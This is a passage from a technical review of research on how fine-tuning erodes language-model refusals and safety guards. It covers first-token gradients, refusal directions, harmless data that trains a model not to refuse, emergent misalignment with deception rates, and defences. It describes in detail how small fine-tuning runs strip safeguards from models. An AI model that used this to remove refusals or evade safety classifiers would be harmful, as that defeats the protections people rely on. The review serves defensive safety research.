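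This makes refusals easy to unlearn. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and each later token a probability of 0.5. The loss is 6.9 on the first token and 0.7 on each of the others, so training pushes hardest on the token that safety training had suppressed. When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

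To test whether the first tokens matter causally, they held them in place. Their modified loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for token t by

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(β_t · log(p_tuned / p_aligned)))

where p_tuned and p_aligned are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give the token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model moves away from the original. If a token has become ten times as likely, β = 2 reduces its gradient to 2% of normal, while β = 0.1 leaves 89%. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

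With this loss, training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. After training on SAMSum, a harmless dataset of chat summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarised almost as well. Accuracy on mathematics problems was lower, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

This is good evidence that the opening words matter, but it explains damage from harmful data better than damage from benign data, which has no refusals to overturn. Benign answers may still open differently from the model's own, which would also produce large gradients on the first tokens. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this idea in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones generated by a small Llama model.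 Training that model on its own answers did far less harm than training it on the original answers. Because the experiment replaced whole answers, it can't show that the openings made the difference.

### Refusals that depend on a few directions

Another explanation is that only a small part of a model's weights and hidden states controls refusal, so a small change in the wrong place can switch it off. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how concentrated this control is. For each harmful prompt they took the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights. They then averaged over prompts to get the Fisher matrix:

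F = average of g gᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average of (g·v)², which is large if a small step along v strongly changes the chance of a refusal. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 Alpaca examples. In one block of the last layer, the greatest sensitivity rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but damages a late stage of processing that turns this recognition into a refusal.

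The rise in sensitivity doesn't establish this, because the lost refusals could have caused it. The gradient is small while the model confidently refuses and grows once the model stops. But that wouldn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers.

Guo and colleagues also copied the hidden state after the last layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. But only the output layer comes after that hidden state, so copying it amounts to copying the aligned model's choice of first word, which gives little evidence about where the damage occurred.

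Their recovery experiments are more informative. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model to recognise harm in general, so most of that ability had probably survived the tuning. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase also lowered the rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. This is weaker evidence, since the same method worked on the raw pretrained Llama 2.

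If refusals and a new task depend on the same weights, training on the task can also move those weights in a direction that reduces refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and for the task mostly point in opposing directions, even when the task is mathematics or programming. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this conflict by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. With one selection method, attacks succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. Conflict made the damage worse, but the model lost most of its refusals even when there was little conflict.

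### Alignment data that resemble the new task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety training is also more fragile if its examples resemble the later fine-tuning task. Llama 2's safety data aren't public, so they trained their own chat models from the pretrained version. Each model learned from the same general conversations but a different set of safety examples, chosen by how similar their hidden states were to those of the later task. The table shows the results when the later task was Alpaca, with and without further safety examples mixed in.

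| Safety examples in the original training | Harmful answers after Alpaca (%) | Harmful answers after Alpaca mixed with safety data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 31.7 |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3 | 32.7 |
| 1,000 random | 56.3 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7 | 27.7 |
| 5,000 random | 41.3 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7 | 17.3 |
| All (about 7,700) | 32.3 | 21.7 |

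Hsiung and colleagues emphasise the 10.33-point gap between the most and least similar 5,000 examples in the last column. Without the mixed-in safety data, the gap is 5 points. With 1,000 examples it is 3 points, and a random selection did worse than either the most or the least similar examples. After tuning on harmful examples, the models with the 5,000 least similar examples were slightly less safe than those with the most similar ones. Similarity may have some effect, but in the first column the number of safety examples matters more.

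### Harmless examples that train a model not to refuse

Chat models refuse some harmless prompts because the prompts sound dangerous. Training a model to answer them should reduce these mistakes, but it may also teach the model to refuse less in general. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens.

In one experiment, the researchers added alarming words to ordinary instructions and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give the original, harmless answers. When the words always came at the end, the model refused 94% of the instructions before training, and after training it complied with 5% of the harmful requests in a separate test. When the words were scattered through the instructions, the model refused 91% before training, but after training it complied with 69% of the harmful requests.

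Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. If the alarming words are always in one place, the model can learn to ignore that place and keep refusing elsewhere. It can't use this shortcut when the words are scattered, so it learns to refuse less. For this to happen, the model also has to refuse often at first. With a single scattered word, it refused only 33% of the instructions, and the later compliance rate was 11%.

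They then rewrote whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, and again kept the harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of these examples as harmful. Training on them raised the model's average harmfulness on one benchmark to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 for openly harmful ones. Another test held the source questions and answers constant, and harmfulness rose steadily as the rewritten instructions provoked more refusals. Most of these comparisons used one training run per condition, but the main effect also appeared in a smaller Llama model and in a Qwen3 model.

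This shows that screening training data for harmful content can miss what a model learns from the data. It explains little of the damage from ordinary datasets, because aligned models already rarely refuse ordinary instructions.

### Aggressive training settings

Large training steps make all of these problems worse. In the 2023 experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers after tuning on Alpaca. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate until it levelled off, and recommended a lower rate as a simple precaution.

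Guo and colleagues' results show how much the training method matters. They trained models for five passes through either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack success (%) | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
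| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (%) | 68.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attack success (%) | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU (%) | 74.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 71.7 |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning removed most of the refusals, while LoRA removed none. But full fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by 14 points, and with 5,000 examples the score fell almost to the level of guessing. No developer would release a model damaged this badly, so the figures for full fine-tuning come partly from settings that were too aggressive for the task. LoRA doesn't fully protect a model, though. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA version of Llama answered 45% of the harmful requests but had lost only 3 points on MMLU, so a developer who checked only its general ability could easily release it.

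### How far newer models are affected

Other measurements from 2026 show much less damage from benign data. Wang and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Afterward, the models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, were between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 means a clear refusal.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose their training settings by accuracy on the new task, as a developer would. They used LoRA to tune four models on mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked answers (Science10k), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and multiple-choice questions (ARC). Then they gave each model 1,840 unsafe prompts and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers.

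| Answers judged harmful (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

On the mathematics and science data, no model's rate rose by more than 2 points, and Qwen3 4B became much safer. The two large increases, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably false. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so even when someone asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although they gave no help. Llama Guard is itself a fine-tuned classifier, and a harmful request followed by the letter C is nothing like its training data. The BoolQ figures are doubtful for the same reason, since that dataset trains models to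 give one-word answers.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a conclusion. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The choice of judge matters too, because some judges score harmful content and others score compliance. All four models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, since a model can respond to an unsafe prompt with safe advice. For the smallest Llama, compliance rose during training on Alpaca while harmfulness fell.

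Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama tuned on Dolly complied with 73% of unsafe prompts under one seed and 82% under another. Differences of a few points between single runs, including some in Hsiung and colleagues' table, therefore mean little. But tuning raised compliance substantially in every combination of model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tried, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

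Benign fine-tuning can still make fairly recent models refuse less often, but how much less depends heavily on the data, the training method and the test. The models in these 2026 refusal tests have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

### Defences

Developers can protect refusals during training, repair the weights afterwards or put a separate safety check around the tuned model. The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the new data, but according to *AsFT* (2025), two defences that did this worked only within a narrow range of learning rates. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, penalise departures from the original model and strengthen the penalty when a training batch looks risky. Across five models trained on harmful data, this lowered the attack success rate from about 97% to between 2% and 9%.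 Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, leave the tuned model as it is and add a small network that reads its hidden states and blocks harmful prompts. This cut the share of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, but it doesn't restore the model's own refusals. Protection can also make a model worse at its task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Safe LoRA, which removes weight changes that seem to conflict with safety, it usually lowered the Llama models' accuracy.

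### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, sometimes recommended violence or argued for human extinction in reply to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from a loss of refusals, which shows only when a user makes a harmful request.

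The broad effect depends on the apparent purpose of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that it largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. The paper attributes the effect to internal features for a harmful character, which the model already has and the narrow training activates. Removing these features from the hidden states throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a common mechanism. Three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were the same in every misaligned model it examined.

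Other researchers doubt that the effect needs a special explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the original model already represents the narrow training data and the unrelated questions as similar, in which case the spread would be ordinary generalisation. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this effect largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

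The broadest recent comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, if both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training data, and if the model hasn't simply become less capable. They used LoRA to tune eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they report

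Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before tuning and 80% after, Δ would be 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Mean Δ, all behaviours | Δ for deception | Change in refusal rate (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
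| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The two Gemma 3 models misbehaved more after tuning even though they refused slightly more often, so a drop in refusals can't fully explain the misbehavior. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change, which means the bad answers were responsible, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Model size made no clear difference.

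Some of the increase may still reflect general damage. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, and several models gave many more incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues excluded those answers, so the remaining ones may not be typical. They also trained each combination only once.

A single overall rate can hide much of the change. On the eight questions researchers usually ask, models tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, yet discrimination had increased, with a Δ of 0.18. Gemma 4 looks fairly resistant overall, but its Δ for deception is 0.425.

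Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to the LoRA adapters changing too little of the model, rather than to the model resisting misalignment. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not change the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. Full fine-tuning would show which explanation is correct.

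## How the two failures differ, and guards tuned on unrelated data

Fine-tuning can make a guard worse at ranking unseen prompts, and it can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. In both cases the model gets worse on text that its new training data didn't cover. But the losses differ, so researchers need different tests to detect them and different methods to repair them.

| | Guard fine-tuned on safety labels | Chat model that stops refusing |
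|---|---|---|
| Training target | The correct safety label | An answer to the request |
| What the model can lose | The correct order of scores on unfamiliar text | The tendency to refuse harmful requests |
| Direction of errors | Both missed harm and false alarms | Mostly too much compliance |
| Test that detects the loss | AUROC on unseen safe and unsafe text, compared with the base model | Share of harmful requests that the model helps with |
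| Repairs | More varied training data, written explanations, or a return to the base model with a new threshold | A few safety examples, a limit on how far refusals can change, or a separate guard |

Wang and colleagues compare training sets by the change in behaviour that each example requires. A harmful request paired with a helpful answer requires a chat model to comply where it would have refused. An ordinary cooking question requires almost no change, because the model would have answered it anyway, which fits the smaller damage from benign data. A safety label requires a guard to correct a wrong verdict, never to comply with a request, so any harm to the guard is a side effect of training it to be correct.

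That side effect can make a model too strict or too lenient. Alderete and colleagues' classifiers flagged too many harmless prompts, while the guards tested on MOOD missed almost all the insecure code. Chat models mostly err towards answering, with exceptions such as the Qwen3 model that became safer after training on mathematics.

A test of refusals should cover the whole answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tuned a coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model gave a refusal a probability of at least 90% at the start of its answer, but in 22 of those cases it went on to write harmful content. The test should also include harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones.

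### Worse ranking and lost refusals

A guard can get worse at ranking unseen prompts even though every training step improves its labels. Suppose its unsafe score is

score = a · (harmful intent) + b · (alarming words)

with a = 1 and b = 0.2 before tuning. In the training set, every unsafe prompt has a value of 1 for both features and every safe prompt has 0 for both. The gradients on a and b are then equal, so training raises both by the same amount, say to a = 2 and b = 1.2. The score of the unsafe training prompts rises from 1.2 to 3.2, and the safe ones stay at zero.

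One unseen prompt, a politely disguised harmful request, has an intent of 0.5 and no alarming words, so its score rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Another, a question about killing a Python process, has no harmful intent but a value of 1 for alarming words, so its score rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The harmless question now ranks above the harmful request, and testing on the training set would not reveal the mistake.

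A chat model can mostly stop refusing harmful requests without any such change in order. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are 5, 4 and 2 for three harmful requests and −3 and −6 for two harmless ones. If fine-tuning lowers all five by 8, the model refuses even the first request less than 5% of the time. The harmful requests still have higher log-odds than the harmless ones, so the AUROC calculated from these numbers is 1.0 both before and after tuning. This loss of refusals is more like a guard's misplaced threshold than a worse ranking.

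Real fine-tuning won't lower every request's refusal score equally. To check how close it comes, a researcher could rank harmful and harmless requests by the model's probability of refusing them, before and after tuning, and compare the AUROC of the two rankings. If AUROC barely changed while refusals disappeared, a nearly uniform shift would explain most of the lost refusals.

### Evidence that recognition survives

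For this account to be right, a chat model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it stops refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Hidden states at the end of the message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

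The team then calculated a "harmfulness direction" from the first point and a "refusal direction" from the second, each the difference between two average hidden states. To separate their effects, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states pushed the model towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". So the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request, and the refusal direction mostly affects whether it declines.

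After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the model began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but its internal harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, report a similar result for benign data. After they tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ordinary instructions, its hidden states shifted only slightly along a harmfulness direction but much further along a direction associated with compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups in a two-dimensional plot, though such a plot doesn't precisely measure how well a model ranks difficult cases.

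Tian and colleagues tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, and all three then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. Probes trained on the late layers of the same models still separated harmful from benign cybersecurity requests with an AUROC above 0.97. Because new probes were trained for each tuned model, this shows that the information was still present, but not that the model could still use it. The harmful and benign requests may also differ in wording, which would make them easier for the probes to separate.

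In a stricter test, Shire and Kim (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026) trained harm probes on one version of a language model and applied them unchanged to the next. In 18 tests on public releases, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The false positive rate was much less stable, rising in one case from 1% to 15%.

None of these updates was meant to remove refusals, so the results don't directly show what happens during alignment erosion. But several of the updates turned a raw pretrained model into a chat model, and a probe fitted before that training ranked prompts almost equally well afterwards. The distinction between harmful and harmless text therefore exists in the model before developers train it to refuse, which makes it more plausible that the distinction can remain after fine-tuning removes the refusals.

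The evidence is mixed. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers badly damaged two models' ability to judge, when asked, whether a request was harmful, although another training method left that ability largely intact. An explicit judgement is an output, so training could disrupt it while the hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But that distinction is of little use to the person running the model if it no longer affects any output.

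An operator who can read the hidden states can still use the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it, Latent Guard, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that had successfully jailbroken a chat model. Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 caught 18%. On prompts that use a fixed jailbreak template, Llama Guard 3 caught 91% and Latent Guard 54%. These figures are accuracies at one threshold, so they don't show which detector ranks prompts better overall.

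Restoring refusals directly requires more care, because a change that pushes the model towards refusal on every request also affects harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to Llama 3's hidden states at the most effective layer, the model refused all the harmless instructions in the test. Lowering a guard's threshold has the same drawback.

### What the two failures share

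Both failures arise because a loss computed on a narrow dataset doesn't constrain behaviour on other inputs. A training step on one example can change a guard's score for an unseen prompt, just as it can change a chat model's log-odds of refusing.

When a guard is trained on safety labels, the loss depends on the same score that is used to rank unseen prompts. Training on an example therefore usually helps with unseen prompts that resemble it and have the same label. When a chat model is trained to write summaries, the loss measures its summaries, so any change in its refusals is a side effect.

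The effect can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. Tian and colleagues tuned a coding model on three harmful datasets, two about code and one about general topics. The general dataset weakened the model's refusals of malicious coding requests the most, raising the attack success rate to between 92% and 98% on three benchmarks.

Because the two failures share a cause, both may be reduced by adding a term to the loss that depends on behaviour outside the new dataset. Replay does this for guards. Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, does it for chat models, using only eight fixed safety prompts. One term in its loss keeps the model's predictions for the first token of an answer close to the original model's, and another trains the model to complete a full refusal. On average, SafeHold lowered attack success by 72 points compared with undefended tuning, while the models refused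 2.7% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Four combinations of model and data

So far the comparison has paired guards with safety labels and chat models with other data. The other two combinations are also possible.

| | Safety labels (on-task) | Unrelated data (off-task) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing guard | Learns the new labels but may rank unfamiliar text worse | May stop giving usable verdicts, or give less accurate ones |
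| Chat model | Becomes a guard, and may lose its refusals if it must also chat | May comply with more harmful requests |

A guard tuned on unrelated data has something in common with both cases. Like a chat model whose alignment has eroded, it had learned a safety behaviour that the new data don't exercise. But that behaviour is classification, so researchers should measure the damage by testing how well it classifies, as they would for any other guard.

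### Three guards tuned on Alpaca

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues studied this case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard (7 billion, built on Mistral), each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca. They used LoRA on a compressed, 4-bit version of each model and made three passes through the data.

Afterwards, they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its outputs for keywords. They counted an output as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it gave harmful content, and as ambiguous if it did neither.

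They also examined hidden states in the last layer, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, including some repeats. Their separation score is the distance between the two groups' average hidden states, divided by the sum of the groups' spreads. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between prompts in two models. It is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

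Each table cell gives results for the original guard, the tuned guard, and a guard tuned with the protective method described below.

| | Refusals, out of 20 | Harmful answers, out of 20 | Ambiguous outputs, out of 20 | Separation score | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 → 0 → 15 | 0 → 0 → 1 | 3 → 20 → 4 | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.00 → 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 → 3 → 5 | 1 → 2 → 2 | 18 → 15 → 13 | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.83 |
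| WildGuard | 7 → 1 → 4 | 0 → 1 → 0 | 13 → 18 → 16 | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.86 |

Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero. In a separate test of WildGuard on four benchmarks of harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after tuning. With the protective method, it was 3.6%.

Hossain and colleagues explain the collapse of Granite Guardian with their specialisation hypothesis, which holds that a guard stores the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions of its hidden states. On this view, classification is efficient, but a small change to those directions can destroy it.

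### Fisher-weighted regularisation

Their protective method adds a penalty for changing the hidden states of safety prompts during training:

L_total = L_task + λ · L_safe

L_safe = average over x of Σ_ℓ ‖ F_ℓ ⊙ U_ℓ (h_ℓ(x; θ) − h_ℓ(x; θ0)) ‖²

Here x is one of the 80 safety prompts, h_ℓ is its hidden state in layer ℓ, θ0 is the original weights and θ is the current ones. The matrix U_ℓ picks out 32 directions, F_ℓ gives each a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a hidden state moves in a direction with a large weight in F_ℓ, the loss rises sharply. Movement outside the 32 directions does not add to this loss, so the guard can still use those directions to learn the new task.

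To choose the directions, the method calculates how the hidden states vary within the harmful group and within the harmless group. It then adds the difference between the two groups' averages, multiplied by five so that it dominates. The method includes this difference because it separates the groups, whereas the remaining directions mostly capture variation among prompts of the same kind.

The weight of direction u_j is the average of (u_j · h)² over the safety prompts, where h is the hidden state. The weights are then rescaled to have a mean of 1. Hossain and colleagues call this an approximation of Fisher information, but the weight measures only how large the hidden state is in that direction. Fisher information is an average of squared gradients and measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a given quantity.

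The hidden state can be large in a direction that doesn't help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose it is about 10 in one direction for every prompt, while in another it is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The average squares are 100 and 1, so the rescaled weights are 1.98 and 0.02. Because the penalty squares the weights, it protects the uninformative direction 10,000 times as strongly as the informative one.

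The method also adjusts λ, the overall strength of the penalty, every 20 steps. If s is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the task loss and the penalty, the published update simplifies to

λ_new = λ · (1 − 0.025 · s)

The penalty therefore gets stronger when the two gradients conflict (s below zero). But three passes over 2,000 examples in batches of 32 take only about 190 steps, enough for nine updates to λ. Starting from 0.1, λ could only end between 0.08 and 0.125, so the adjustment can have made little difference.

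The general idea is still sensible because the penalty constrains the model on prompts that Alpaca doesn't cover. A simpler version with equal weights and a fixed λ might work just as well.

### What the refusal counts measure

Llama Guard 3 should respond to a harmful prompt with "unsafe" rather than a refusal, so a keyword search for refusals would miss its correct answers. This probably explains why, before tuning, 18 of its 20 outputs were ambiguous and only one was a refusal. After tuning on Alpaca, it refused three times, so by this measure the tuning made it slightly safer, but a change of two prompts out of 20 could easily be chance.

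Llama Guard 3 also had little refusal behavior to lose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that its developers built it from a raw pretrained model, not from a chat model that had learned to refuse.

Granite Guardian's original refusal rate of 85% is harder to interpret, because that guard normally answers "Yes" or "No". Either it was responding as a chat model, or the search counted some of its verdicts as refusals. The figure does not equal its recall in either case.

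Keyword scores are also limited more generally, because matching fixed terms doesn't show whether a response is harmful in context. For this reason, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences for chat models, doesn't use its keyword-based harm score as a main measure.

WildGuard's attack success rates come from a larger test. The percentages fit a total of 392 prompts, with 36 successes before tuning, 67 after and 14 with the penalty. The increase of 31 after tuning is unlikely to be chance. But a "success" here means Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's output harmful, as if WildGuard were a chatbot. For a guard, the relevant failure is calling a harmful prompt harmless.

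The judge may also be unreliable on such outputs. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 3 misjudged one-letter replies. A short verdict after a harmful prompt is just as unusual, so some of the 36 successes before tuning could be errors by the judge.

Granite Guardian's zeros are open to doubt for a different reason. After tuning, its separation score, its CKA, the distance between the two groups' averages and the cosine similarity with the original hidden states are all 0.00. The first three would be zero if the guard produced the same hidden state for every prompt, and all four would be zero if every hidden state were all zeros.

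A model in that condition would predict the same next token for every prompt, so it couldn't have learned to answer Alpaca's varied instructions. A numerical failure or an error in saving or loading the model seems at least as likely as a real effect of the data. The training settings were also mild, with a learning rate one-fifteenth of the one Elesedy and colleagues used to train their guard adapters, which worked normally after 30 passes through a larger dataset.

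A broken run would also undermine the main evidence for the specialisation hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's hidden states lay within the 32 safety directions, and they conclude that training had targeted those directions. But if the tuned hidden states were all zeros, the change would be the original hidden states with their signs reversed, and the 77% would measure a property of the original guard rather than an effect of training.

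The other two guards don't show a collapse. WildGuard's separation score rose slightly after tuning, while its refusals fell from seven to one. This resembles a chat model that can still distinguish harmful requests but no longer refuses them. Llama Guard's score fell by about a quarter. The study is therefore good reason to worry about tuning guards on unrelated data, but it doesn't establish that such tuning destroys their ability to classify.

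### Testing the guards' own verdicts

A better test would give each guard its normal instructions and compare its AUROC before and after tuning, using a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. Elesedy and colleagues show how to get a score from Llama Guard by removing any line breaks before the "unsafe" token and using that token's probability.

Researchers should also record how often the guard produces a valid verdict when its output is unrestricted. A guard tuned on Alpaca might start answering prompts instead of classifying them, even though the logits of its verdict words still rank prompts well by harmfulness. An operator could fix that by allowing only the verdict words as output.

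Twenty prompts are too few for this, because at a true rate of 85% the standard error is 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 500 prompts. Repeating the training with different seeds would show whether Granite Guardian's collapse was a one-off. Measuring the tuned guard's loss on unseen Alpaca examples would show whether it had learned anything.

Hossain and colleagues present tuning on Alpaca, an unrelated dataset, as a stand-in for adapting a guard to a field such as medicine or law. But a developer who wanted a medical guard would more likely tune it on medical prompts with safety labels, which is on-task tuning. A realistic test of off-task tuning would use a case where a guard's weights change for another purpose in practice, as can happen when it shares them with a chat model.

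### When a guard and a chat model share weights

Training a chat model on safety labels could also weaken its own refusals. This hardly matters for a guard that only classifies, because other software reads its output. If someone asks it for help with a crime and it writes "unsafe", it has neither refused nor helped. The loss of refusals becomes important when the same model must also answer users.

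There are reasons to expect either result. Training on safety labels doesn't teach a model to comply, so it doesn't involve the change from refusing to answering that Wang and colleagues found so damaging. Labelling also requires the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But training on one-word verdicts strongly changes the first token the model produces, and refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Models tuned on yes-or-no questions also often gave one-word replies to safety prompts.

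Researchers could tune a chat model on safety labels, then test whether it still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones in its ordinary chat format, without the classification instructions. They would need to separately count replies that are only a label, because a reply of "unsafe" isn't evidence that the model would still refuse in a normal conversation.

LoRA-Guard, the system by Elesedy and colleagues, avoids the problem by keeping two paths through one network. If φ turns the input into vectors and f is the chat model's main network, the two outputs are

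chat: h_chat(f(φ(x)))

guard: h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

where f′ is f with the LoRA adapters switched on, and h_chat and h_guard are separate output layers. Training changes only the adapters and the guard's output layer. With the adapters off and the chat output layer in use, the system is exactly the original chat model, so guard training can't alter its refusals. This guarantee depends on keeping the adapters separate. If a developer merged them into the shared weights, the chat model would change too.

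The arrangement saves memory, since the guard adds only 3 million parameters to the 1-billion-parameter chat model. But the guard still needs its own full pass over the text, because the adapters change the hidden states.

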